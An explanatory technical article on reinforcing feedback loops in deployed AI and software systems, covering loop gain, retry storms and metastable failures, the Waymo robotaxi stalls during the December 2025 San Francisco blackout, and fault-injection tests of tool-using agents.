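# Detecting and Automatically Breaking Reinforcing Feedback Loops in Deployed AI Systems

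## What a reinforcing feedback loop is and where AI systems form one

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output returns to it as input. The loop is reinforcing if the returning output increases or sustains the behaviour that produced it. Deployed AI systems form such loops with their own text, software tools, one another and their users, and a loop can repeat many times before anyone notices. Stopping one automatically requires knowing what keeps it going, which is easy to see in a 2011 case that involved two very simple pricing programs and no real AI.

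That spring, two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes watching the prices daily until he worked out both sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, which made it slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed the margin to buy profnath's copy if someone ordered it.

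The product of the two multipliers is 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268, so each daily round raised both prices by about 27%, doubling them roughly every three days. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports that the more expensive copy was priced at $2,198,177.95 when Eisen's lab first saw it. Ten rounds of increases at that rate bring the price almost exactly to its peak of $23,698,655.93, reached on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, by the bookseller Dan Gregory (2011), dates Eisen's post to 22 April, three days after profnath's price fell.

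Neither rule is unreasonable on its own. Against a rival with a fixed price, profnath's program would have undercut once and stayed there, and bordeebook's would have added its margin once. Had both sellers used profnath's rule, the product of their multipliers would have been 0.9966, and prices would have drifted down, halving about every 200 rounds. The interaction between the two rules caused the runaway, so nobody could have found it by inspecting one program. After the correction, bordeebook's price of $134.97 was again 1.27059 times profnath's $106.23, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running. If profnath's had been too, prices would have started climbing again and, at the same rate, taken about 51 days to get from $134.97 back to $23.7 million.

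### Loop gain

The number 1.268 is the loop gain: the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small disturbance. A single line of arithmetic covers most of what follows:

x(t+1) = g · x(t) + u

Here x(t) is the strength of the behaviour in round t, g is the loop gain, and u is the outside input in each round.

If g = 0.8, the input u stays at 1, and x starts at 0, the first four rounds give x = 1, 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95. Each round adds less than the one before, and x levels off at u/(1 − g) = 1/0.2 = 5. The loop is reinforcing because it makes the input five times as strong, but x does not grow without limit. If the input then drops to 0, x loses a fifth of its value every round and falls below 1 after eight rounds.

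If g = 1.1 and the loop receives a single disturbance of 1 at the start and no input afterwards, x is 2.6 after ten rounds, 10.8 after 25 and about 117 after 50. The loop itself produces all of this growth. Donella Meadows's *Thinking in Systems* (2008), a primer on how systems behave, gives the doubling time as roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in percent, which is about seven rounds at 10% per round.

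When g is just below 1, small changes in g have a large effect on the output. At g = 0.9, the same lasting input makes the output settle at 10, and at g = 0.99 it settles at 100. A system can therefore pass every stability test even though a small change in its surroundings, such as a second program reacting a little more strongly than before, would multiply its output several times or make it keep growing.

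In a balancing feedback loop, the returning output reduces the behaviour that produced it, so g in the equation is negative. With g = −0.5, a lasting input of 1 settles at about 0.67, lower than it would without the loop. Meadows gives the example of a thermostat, which turns the furnace on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, and contrasts it with a savings account, where more money earns more interest, which adds more money. Balancing loops can also fail. If the correction is larger than the error (g = −1.1, for instance), x swings from side to side and each swing is bigger than the last, so whether a disturbance dies out depends on the size of g, not its sign. Meadows adds that the information can arrive too late or the action can be too weak to matter. A brake for a reinforcing loop is itself a balancing loop, so it can fail in the same ways.

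The booksellers had no balancing loop like the one in a normal market, where a price that nobody will pay comes down. As far as Eisen could reconstruct them, the two rules set prices based only on each other's prices, and neither had what he calls a "sanity check".

The equation is a simplification. Real growth eventually hits a ceiling when the money or server capacity runs out, and the gain may change as x does. A more basic difficulty for AI systems is that x has to be something one can count, such as prices, tool calls or dollars spent. The meaning of a paragraph cannot be counted directly.

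### Growth, repetition and useful iteration

People who work on AI use the word "loop" for things that have little in common, and the confusion is worst with agents. An agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action, calls a tool such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and reads the result. Today's agents mostly run on large language models, which read and write text in fragments called tokens. Because every agent works by repeating these steps, finding a loop in its code doesn't show that it has a reinforcing feedback loop.

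Loops in AI systems are usually intentional and useful. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) describes coding agents that run the code they have written, correct the errors and try again, and that do best with a clear goal. Each pass gives the agent new evidence, such as a failed test, an error message or a changed file. The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes the controller of such a loop as using this evidence to select the next step or end the run. The survey also warns that the evidence may be partial, delayed or out of date. Iteration can then go wrong, as when an agent keeps reading an old test report and so keeps trying to repair a bug it has already fixed.

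The booksellers' loop has a gain above 1, so it grows. A loop can also repeat endlessly at constant strength, which is probably the less intuitive failure. Suppose an agent tries to open a file that does not exist. It receives an error, adds the error to its history, reads the history and tries to open the same file again. Let x be 1 in a round where the agent makes this attempt and 0 otherwise. The values of x are then 1, 1, 1, 1, so the loop continues without growing.

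This loop is reinforcing because each attempt produces the input that triggers the next. No user or clock prompts the agent again, so u is zero and the loop alone holds x at 1, which makes its gain exactly 1. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) likewise counts a simple agent stuck in a loop among the instabilities that can arise without a second agent. A practical test is to imagine cutting the return path. The behaviour would stop if the loop was sustaining it and continue if something outside the loop was responsible.

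*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes both a feedback loop and a process that only repeats. Researchers trying to make agents waste resources prompted two of them, Ash and Flux, to relay each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. It was a feedback loop because each message caused the next, long after the initial prompt. In the same tests, a relay task left behind a scheduled job with no end date. Somebody should delete that job, since it would also run forever, but it is not a feedback loop because a clock starts each run and the output of one run need not affect the next.

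Sixty thousand tokens in nine days is a low rate, under 7,000 a day. Repetition can use far more because an agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step. If each round adds 500 tokens to the history, 100 rounds make the model read about 2.5 million tokens, even though the agent repeats the same small action. And when that action is sending an email or placing an order, repeating it can harm the recipients even if x stays constant.

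*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) examines whether the text alone shows which kind of loop is running. At each step, a language model receives only its last output and the same instruction. Each output is converted into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the distances between embeddings show how far the meaning has moved. The paper defines three regimes: contractive loops settle in one region of meaning, oscillatory loops cycle among several, and exploratory loops never settle. With the same model, the outputs settled when the instruction was to paraphrase and kept wandering when it was to negate, so the instruction made the difference. None of the experiments produced an oscillatory loop.

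This vocabulary is useful, but it describes an agent's movement rather than its progress. An agent that has finished its job and one that is stuck on a missing file would both look contractive. Telling them apart requires knowing what the agent was supposed to achieve.

### Five return paths

A feedback loop needs a path from the system's output back to its input, and people often look for that path in the wrong place. The essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* borrows a distinction from control engineering: in an open-loop system the inputs are independent of the outputs, while in a closed-loop system the outputs return as inputs. Even if a language model's internal parameters never change, a memory or just a conversation history closes the loop. One commenter on the essay argues that a true closed loop must also feed back an evaluation of how well the output met some objective. That requirement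 is sensible for a system meant to improve itself, but it is too strict for runaway behaviour, since the booksellers' programs evaluated nothing.

The shortest loop runs through **the model's own text**, and each pass takes milliseconds. A language model writes one token at a time, and every token becomes part of the input for the next, so a phrase that has appeared twice can become more likely to appear a third time. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, found that the reasoning starts repeating ideas before it repeats itself word for word.

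A loop can also run through **tools and the environment**, when an agent acts, something outside the model changes or replies, and the agent reads the result. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program that calls a language model again each time the model requests a web search. The program adds each request to the message history and sends the longer history back to the model. The loop ends if the model stops requesting searches, but the program sets no limit of its own. Each pass through the loop takes as long as a model call plus a tool call, typically seconds, though a slow job can extend it to hours.

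The output may also pass through **other AI systems**, as with Ash and Flux, or through simpler programs like the booksellers'. Such a loop can do harm even if it doesn't grow without limit. Hammond and colleagues report that when German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms that took competitors into account, margins rose by 28% where two stations faced each other. Prices there rose and stayed high, which looks more like the gain of 0.8 than the gain of 1.1, but drivers still paid more. The speed of these loops varies enormously. The booksellers' programs took a day per round, while the trading algorithms involved in the flash crash of 2010 acted much faster than the people supervising them.

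Users close a loop when a system's output changes what they do next. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of a recommender system. Someone picks a video, the system suggests similar ones, the person picks among those, and their existing preference grows stronger. A single click takes seconds, but a change in taste probably takes days or weeks.

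The longest loop runs through **future training data**. Kolt and colleagues point to algorithms that predict house prices. The predictions influence what people pay, and the resulting prices feed later predictions. Text from language models likewise ends up on the public internet and then in the training sets of later models, where old errors could compound. The severity of this problem is disputed. Hammond and colleagues cite preliminary work suggesting that concern about training models on other models' output is overblown. Each pass through the loop takes as long as collecting data and retraining, often months. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter what they predict, notes that the effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

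The same gain produces growth at very different speeds on these paths. The loop with g = 1.1 grows 117-fold over 50 rounds. At ten milliseconds a round, that takes half a second, and only another program can intervene in time. At one round a day it takes seven weeks, which is enough time for a person to intervene if someone is monitoring the loop. At one retraining every three months it takes more than twelve years, and the people who built the first model may well have left by then.

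Slow loops leave time for human judgement, which fast loops mostly do not. But a slow loop can be hard to notice, because each round changes little enough to pass for normal variation, and anyone who waits for proof may be looking at data that the loop has already altered. Kolt and colleagues argue that in systems of this kind, an early intervention based on thin evidence can prevent harm that a later, better-informed one cannot.

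## Loops that continue after their trigger has gone

Early intervention matters in fast loops too, because beyond a certain point a loop can continue without whatever started it. The event that starts a loop is its trigger, and the mechanism that keeps it going afterwards is its sustaining cause. The two can be largely unrelated. A one-minute network fault may leave a backlog that keeps a service down all day, and repairing the network does not clear the backlog.

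A metastable failure is a bad state that persists after the shock that caused it has ended. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern and regards the loop that sustains the failure as its root cause, since many different triggers can lead to the same failure. The engineer Brooker (2021) calls that point uncontroversial.

The slides for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) give a minimal example. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Something else on the machine cuts its capacity to 600, some requests go unanswered, and the clients resend them, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep failing and clients keep resending them. In a retry storm like this one, clients sustain an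 overload by resending requests that the overload delayed.

Amazon's cloud had a similar failure, on a much larger scale, on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the errors in DynamoDB, a database that other Amazon services depend on, from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m., but the whole disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. on 20 October. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that EC2, which rents out virtual servers, got worse once the database was back. Thousands of the leases that EC2 uses to track its machines had expired during the database outage. Panto's *Inside AWS Latest Outage* describes how the software that manages those machines tried to renew all the leases and made no headway against the backlog. Throttling and restarts cleared the queues around 5:28 a.m., almost three hours after the trigger had gone. AWS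 lists later load balancer problems separately, so this backlog doesn't explain the whole disruption.

### One server and a full queue

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) works through a retry storm small enough to check by hand. One server handles 10 requests a second on average. Clients send 9.5 new requests a second, wait up to 9 seconds for an answer, and resend an unanswered request up to 3 times. The queue has room for 100 requests. Between seconds 200 and 400 of the simulation, the clients send 20 new requests a second.

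During the spike, 20 requests arrive each second and 10 leave, so the queue fills in about ten seconds. A request that joins behind 100 others waits 100/10 = 10 seconds, but its client gives up after 9. Nothing removes the abandoned request from the queue, so the server still processes it a second later. By then a copy of the request has joined the back of the queue, and the server stays as busy as before while producing almost nothing useful.

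At second 400 the load drops back to 9.5 requests a second. If clients never resent anything, the queue would now shrink by half a request a second and empty in about 200 seconds. But one retry for every 19 new requests is enough to stop it from shrinking. In the simulation the queue stayed full for more than 600 seconds after the spike, three times as long as the spike lasted.

The loop gain here depends on the length of the queue. When the queue is short, a few extra requests don't push any others past the 9-second limit, and the disturbance dies out. When it is nearly full, each extra request makes others late, and their clients send copies. In the model, the tipping point is a queue of roughly 65 to 75 requests. The same server under the same load can therefore settle in either of two states, and the spike moves it from the good one to the bad one.

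After the spike, cutting arrivals to 8 a second cleared the queue quickly, even though retries continued at first. The model allows at most 20 requests to be waiting for a retry at any time, and its formula limits the rate at which they return to the queue to 3 × 20 / (4 × 9) ≈ 1.7 a second. At that rate, normal load plus retries comes to 11.2 requests a second, which is more than the server can handle. Throttled load plus retries comes to 9.7, slightly less than the server can handle, so the queue starts to drain, waits fall below 9 seconds, and the retries stop.

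In the model, a longer queue makes this trap possible, because a request must have about 90 others ahead of it before it waits 9 seconds. A low load does not rule out the trap. In a second example, inspired by an industrial service, 0.5 requests a second pass through two servers in a row, the slower of which can handle 2.8 a second. Clients of the first may retry 5 times and clients of the second 3 times, so if both layers resend, one request can become 6 × 4 = 24 attempts. Alvaro and colleagues prove that a full queue in their model always empties eventually, but in this example it takes about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, for the influence of the model's starting state to fade.

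### What ended real outages

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, then added one from inside Twitter. The 22 cases come from 11 organisations. Retries were the most common sustaining cause, reported in "more than 50%" of incidents and listed for 12 of the 21 public cases. Engineers' errors and hidden bugs made up about 45% of the triggers. Most of the outages lasted hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

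These figures cover only metastable failures that were bad enough to publish. Huang and colleagues were looking for the pattern and often had to judge from incomplete reports, so the figures can't show what share of all outages are metastable. Their finding that at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade fit the pattern comes closer to showing that share, but only for one company.

In many of the cases, engineers began by fixing the trigger, for example rolling back a faulty configuration. This often wasn't enough, and the most common further step was load shedding, deliberately refusing or dropping part of the incoming work. The study reports it in over 55% of incidents, and the list shows it in 13 of the 21. Huang and colleagues add that engineers who don't understand the loop can't tell how much load to shed, which prolongs outages and leads to more destructive steps such as rebooting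 servers.

### Components that work alone and fail together

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that load shedding relieves the symptoms of a failure without removing its cause. They look for the cause in how components interact. One example is a server and a program that resends late requests. The server's distance from health is the number of queued requests beyond what it can process in one step, and processing requests never increases that number. The retry program's distance from health is its surplus of unanswered requests. Crossing off answered requests lowers that surplus, and resending late ones doesn't raise it. In a reasonable environment, each component reduces its own distance to zero.

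When the two programs run together, each can make conditions bad for the other. Every resent request lengthens the server's queue. The server then spends time answering copies of requests it has already answered, which removes nothing from the retry program's list. As with the two booksellers, inspecting either program alone would turn up nothing wrong. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call such a cycle a metastable fault and prove, within their model, that no metastable failure can occur without one. Whether the fault leads to a failure depends on the order in which the components do their work.

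Their remedies therefore change the order in which requests are served. With exponential back-off, a client waits longer after each failed attempt, for example 1 second, then 2, 4 and 8, until the pauses are long enough for the server to catch up, though some answers then come late. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to keep first requests and retries in separate queues and to serve first requests before retries. In the example from Alvaro and colleagues, the 9.5 new requests a second would then almost always be answered in time and generate no new retries, while the server would use its remaining capacity of 0.5 requests a second to clear the old retries. Limiting the number of retries does not by itself stop the loop, as the server with 3 retries shows.

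The objection is more convincing as advice to designers than as advice for an emergency. Even for designers, the evidence comes from models, not production systems. Serving first requests before retries can't help while the spike lasts, because a server that handles 10 requests a second can't keep up with 20 new ones in any order. It also requires a server that can tell retries from first requests. An operator can throttle traffic without knowing what sustains the loop, which few operators know during an outage.

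### Retry storms in AI services

Software that calls language models has the same weakness, often in a worse form, because agents make many calls and each call is slow and expensive. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a retry storm during a test of a gateway, a program that passes requests to several AI providers and switches to another when one fails. A hundred agents were running in parallel when the provider returned a brief error. They all retried after the same fixed interval, so they repeatedly hit the provider's rate limit together, and 25% of requests failed permanently. Providers also charge for failed attempts that break off partway through an answer.

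Pandey and Singh reproduced the pattern in a simulation with 100 simultaneous failovers against a mock provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. At that limit, 100 requests take between six and seven minutes, so a client that retries every second for a short while will probably fail. With back-off that starts at one second and doubles each wait, nine retries take eight and a half minutes, which is roughly the time needed. Doubling alone would still bring all 100 clients back at the same moments, so back-off is usually combined with jitter, a random offset to each wait that spreads the retries out. In the simulation, back-off with jitter succeeded where fixed intervals had failed. Pandey and Singh also recommend a circuit breaker at the gateway that stops sending requests to a failing provider.

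The simulation shows how retries synchronise and waste a limited resource. It provides less evidence about persistence, because its fixed batch of 100 clients eventually gives up and the overload ends. Zhang and Wang (2026) provide better evidence in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*. They overloaded vLLM, an open-source program that serves language models, on a real graphics processor. Calls arrived at 2.7 times the system's capacity for 107 seconds, then at 0.6 times capacity for twelve minutes. Each client gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times.

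A small Qwen model with retries switched off was serving new calls normally again eight or nine minutes after a surge. When retries were on, no call from the twelve minutes after the surge received a complete answer. Four attempts per call can raise a load of 0.6 times capacity to as much as 2.4 times, so ordinary traffic was enough to keep the model overloaded.

Zhang and Wang tried to break the loop on three models by dropping a call's work as soon as its client left, but only 13–38% of the later calls got through. Their traces suggest that this was because the wait in the queue was about as long as the client's timeout, so a retry typically reached the front less than half a second before it timed out. The system started the work and then dropped it, and the call went to the back of the queue again. On the Qwen model, 79–85% of the prompt text the system processed belonged to work it later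 dropped.

Two older remedies did restore service. A retry budget refuses retries once they exceed a set share of first attempts, here 10% over the past minute, but it left many calls from the surge unanswered. Request coalescing attaches a retry to the work already under way for the same call, so the retry adds no load. It answered every call, though some were late. Combining coalescing with immediate cancellation made things worse again, because the system had already thrown away the work the retry was supposed to join. Delaying each cancellation by 10 seconds solved that problem.

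Agents can also sustain an overload without retries. They resend their whole history at every step, so the server saves time by caching the processed text and processing only what is new. If too many agents are active, their conversations no longer fit in the cache. The server must then reprocess old text, which slows every step, so the agents stay active longer and crowd the cache even more. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, measured the effect by replaying recorded agent sessions. Doubling arrivals for ten minutes cut useful output over the following hour from 138 sessions without the surge to 17. The effects of a one-third surge passed within twenty minutes. Before the surge, the server was using a twelfth of its capacity for processing prompts, so the usual gauges gave little warning.

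In another experiment, Lu and colleagues added a burst of short sessions. When they ended all of these sessions at once, service recovered within two minutes. When they let the sessions finish by themselves, the last one ended after about 25 minutes, but ordinary sessions kept piling up without the trigger and reached 2.4 times their normal number 65 minutes after the burst. Back-off would not have helped here, which supports Farahbakhsh and colleagues' insistence on finding the cause. However, ending the sessions did work, and that is a form of load shedding.

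### How far a brake has to push

A brake that only returns a system to its normal load does not end a metastable failure, because normal load sustains the failure. The load has to fall below the level needed to keep the loop going. In an example by Charapko (2024), a system with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and a normal load of 750 recovers only once its load falls below 500.

Huang and colleagues calculate a load that is always safe by dividing normal capacity by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply load or shrink capacity. If clients may retry twice, each request can become three, so the safe load is a third of capacity. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. One Cassandra database cluster in the study was running at 10–30% of capacity and recovered without intervention once the trigger was gone.

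For the server that can handle 10 requests a second and allows 3 retries, the formula gives a safe load of 10/4 = 2.5, far below the 8 that was enough in the simulation. The formula covers the worst case, while the simulated server never had more than 20 requests waiting for a retry. The lower figure is the more sensible guide when nobody knows how many clients are waiting to resend. Allowing one retry instead of three would double the safe load to 5.

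A load that was safe before a collapse may be too high afterwards. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, a healthy system handled a certain volume of active conversations well, but after a collapse the cache worked poorly at that same volume. From the same state after a surge, the system recovered under lighter traffic but not under heavier traffic.

The brake must also stay on long enough. At 8 arrivals a second, the server's queue shrinks by at most 2 requests a second, and by only about 0.3 while 20 requests are waiting for a retry. Shrinking from 100 to 65 requests would therefore take between 18 seconds and almost two minutes. If the brake were released after ten seconds, at least 80 requests would remain in the queue, and it would fill up again.

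An automatic safeguard can itself keep a loop going after the trigger has gone. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming platform where a program managed a cluster of servers. When an active server failed to send its regular signal, the program put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones had too much work and failed to send their signals, so the program put them to sleep too. Because servers fall asleep faster than they wake up, the load then fell on even fewer machines, and the replacements were overloaded as soon as they woke. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed ones had recovered.

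Farahbakhsh and colleagues use this case to argue against definitions like the one in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues), which describes a metastable failure as a "self-sustaining congestive collapse". The argument is only partly fair, since overloaded servers are part of this loop too, but an alarm based only on queue length could well have missed it. The program as redesigned by Farahbakhsh and colleagues still puts silent servers to sleep, but it first waits longer than a server's wake-up time plus the time allowed for a missing signal, so that replacements are running before anything shuts down.

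## Testing how a system responds to repeated events

The cluster manager on the gaming platform correctly handled a single unresponsive server. It caused damage only when several servers stopped responding at the same time, so a test with one unresponsive server would have missed the fault. Tests of AI systems can easily miss similar faults if they present each problem once and check the answer.

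A repeated event is the same or nearly the same input arriving many times, to one system or to many copies of it at once. A system's sensitivity to repeated events is the difference between its response to the nth identical event and its response to the first. The most useful thing to count is new activity: how many tool calls, messages or requests for help each event causes. If the nth event causes a(n) actions, and each action causes b further events on average, the loop gain at that point is

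g(n) = a(n) · b

A test with a single event measures only g(1), and later values can be much higher. An agent keeps earlier events in its history and may respond to all of them again. A queue or a team of human helpers can handle one extra request but not a thousand. Identical copies of a program also tend to react in the same way at the same moment, which is how retry storms synchronise. Responding differently to repeated events can also be correct, as when an agent tries a broken tool twice and then gives up.

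### The San Francisco blackout

During a power outage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the repeated event for Waymo's robotaxis was a dark traffic signal. A fire at a substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark across the area. Waymo (2026), which is owned by Alphabet, told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated there at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

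Each car followed a reasonable rule, which was to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and, if unsure, to ask a remote assistant to confirm that it could go and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's blog post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

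Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and Waymo says its cars coped for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. it began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park cars or call them back.

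The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Its cars also stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in the affected area, nearly twice per car, though not always at dark signals. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the same day from the city's side. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, so the hotline had a backlog too.

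The two sides disagree about the early hours. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo out of the way. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March that trouble began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The badly placed car suggests that the change at 5 p.m. may have been less sudden than Waymo's account implies, though one car doesn't refute the company's claim that the fleet was coping.

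Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. At the hearing, a Waymo product director said that cars in such a region no longer need to ask remote assistance at dark lights, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). That lowers the number of requests per event, possibly to zero, which is a better remedy than hiring more people to answer them. But it works only for blackouts. It would not have helped the dozens of Waymos stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks show, which ABC7 San Francisco describes in *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

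### Overload or loop?

The blackout may have been simple saturation, in which requests arrive faster than people can answer them and the queue grows until fewer arrive. In saturation, the delay does not affect the number of new requests, as it would in a reinforcing loop. In such a loop, late answers would leave cars standing in the road, where they would block other cars. The blocked cars would then send more requests, which would delay answers further.

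Waymo's account supports every step in this chain except the one from blocked cars to new requests. The filing lists congestion and waiting behind another stationary vehicle among the possible causes of the 1,593 stops. The Commission's definition covers only stops where a car cannot proceed without outside help, so a literal reading implies that congestion was generating requests. Waymo objects that nobody can be certain the car needed help without an expert review of each stop.

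In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and speculates that a poor system for queuing requests could produce "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a staff shortage. But congestion also gives cars fewer occasions to ask for confirmation, because a car stuck at one intersection doesn't reach the next dark signal. Nobody outside Waymo can tell which effect was larger.

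Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. But parts of the city were still without power, and the cars still had to get through dark intersections on their way home. Because the trigger was still present, we can't tell from the late peak whether a feedback loop would have kept the jam going without it.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. His assessment fits saturation well, but a feedback loop running through the streets and the help desk would also be a management failure.

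The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), which wants a limit on the number of robotaxis, points out that Waymo has not disclosed how many requests there were, how long the answers took, or how many cars stalled while waiting. Those figures could settle the question. At the hearing, Waymo said its remote assistance team had about 70 people but declined to give the ratio of operators to cars. If requests per car had risen as answers slowed, while the cars were meeting no more dark signals than before, that would be strong evidence of a loop. The information Waymo has published supports saturation well, while a loop on top of it is plausible but unproved.

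### Injecting faults into agents

Fault injection means deliberately causing errors in a test to see how a system responds. Developers can use it to create small failures, but not events as large as a citywide blackout. For agents, it usually involves a layer between the agent and its tools that sometimes delays a response or returns an error or a damaged result.

Retrying makes sense when a fault is transient, but if the fault is permanent, the agent should find another route or stop. *When Tools Fail* (2026) tests both kinds, each in an explicit form, where the tool reports an error, and an implicit form, where it returns bad data without reporting an error. In one of its examples of a permanent fault, a successful model and a failing model both detect the corrupted data, but the successful one halts while the failing one calls the next tool.

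Agents are poor at telling transient faults from permanent ones. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found no case of an agent making this distinction in the traces it examined. On one set of tasks, agents switched to another tool after 68% of failures and retried after 21%. Some runs called the same failing tool three or more times in a row, with a maximum of 12. Retry behavior also varies widely between models. When *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) made 15% of actions fail at random, Claude Sonnet 5 retried immediately after 71.8% of timeouts and the small open model GPT-OSS 20B after none, so a result for one model is weak evidence of how its replacement will behave.

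*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) has one of the more systematic designs. Each fault has a probability, an effect on the tool's response, and a label for whether a retry can succeed. The faults are grouped into profiles of increasing severity. The light profile makes 7.5% of calls fail, with timeouts, slow responses and empty results. The medium profile raises this to 17.5% and adds rate limits, truncated data, outdated data and changed data formats. The heavy profile makes 27.5% of calls fail, some because of a hard rate limit that no retry can get past.

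Gupta ran 1,280 episodes with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, using only the medium profile and a fault-free baseline. The tasks included booking meetings and handling support tickets. ReAct, a simple agent design that alternates between reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 faults and made 1.2 extra tool calls per fault. Reflexion, which adds self-review after a failure, recovered from a smaller share of faults, 35 of 52, and made more extra calls, 1.8 per fault.

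Agents completed 98.75% of tasks when timeouts were the only fault and 93.75% when rate limits were the only fault. Gupta concludes that agents struggle with rate limits, often abandoning the task instead of retrying. That may be right, but each condition had only 80 episodes, so the difference is four episodes.

The number of extra calls per fault directly measures new activity per event. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) propose another measure in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*. They divide the extra running time a fault causes by the delay injected, and call the result amplification. When they delayed a single step by one second, amplification averaged between 1.05 and 1.3 in a small two-agent demonstration. In ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together, it averaged 48 for a delayed model call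 and 59 for a delayed message.

The ChatDev medians were only 13.9 and 6.6, so a few very long runs account for much of the averages. Language models also take different paths each time they run, and a ChatDev run might well take a minute longer without any fault. A tester who wants to use amplification should first measure how much fault-free runs vary.

A more basic weakness of random faults is that they rarely produce long runs of errors. Gupta's injector makes an independent random draw for each call, so at a failure rate of 17.5%, three calls in a row fail about once in 190 attempts, and five in a row about once in 6,000. An agent could pass the whole benchmark without getting the same error five times in a row. The simulated rate limit also doesn't depend on how fast the agent calls, so an agent that calls the tool rapidly fares no worse than one that waits. Without a return path from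 the agent's calls to the tool's failures, a test can't produce a retry storm.

### Errors that hide a success

Retrying is riskier if the first attempt may have worked, because the retry could create a repeated event for someone else. Suppose an agent sends a welcome message and the server delivers it, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees a timeout and sends the message again, so the customer receives it twice.

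*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a remedy in a simulator. When a tool call's result is unclear, a wrapper around the tool waits briefly and checks whether the intended change has happened. The wrapper reports success if it has, and otherwise retries with the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks again.

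One of the two tasks was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. With blind retries, the share of runs with duplicate actions was 20%, 44% and 72% at low, medium and high fault rates. With the wrapper, it was 0%, 16% and 20%. At the high fault rate, the wrapper also raised task success from 64% to 100%. The other task, recording an invoice, had about as many duplicates, but blind retries still completed it at least 96% of the time, so a test that scored only the final result would have missed nearly all the duplicates.

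The comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the baseline agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Each condition also had only 25 runs. The remaining duplicates are a warning that a check can read outdated information and wrongly indicate that nothing has happened. In a separate run, an agent that checked but never retried had duplicates about 20% of the time, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for blind retries, so most of the reduction seems to come from the check.

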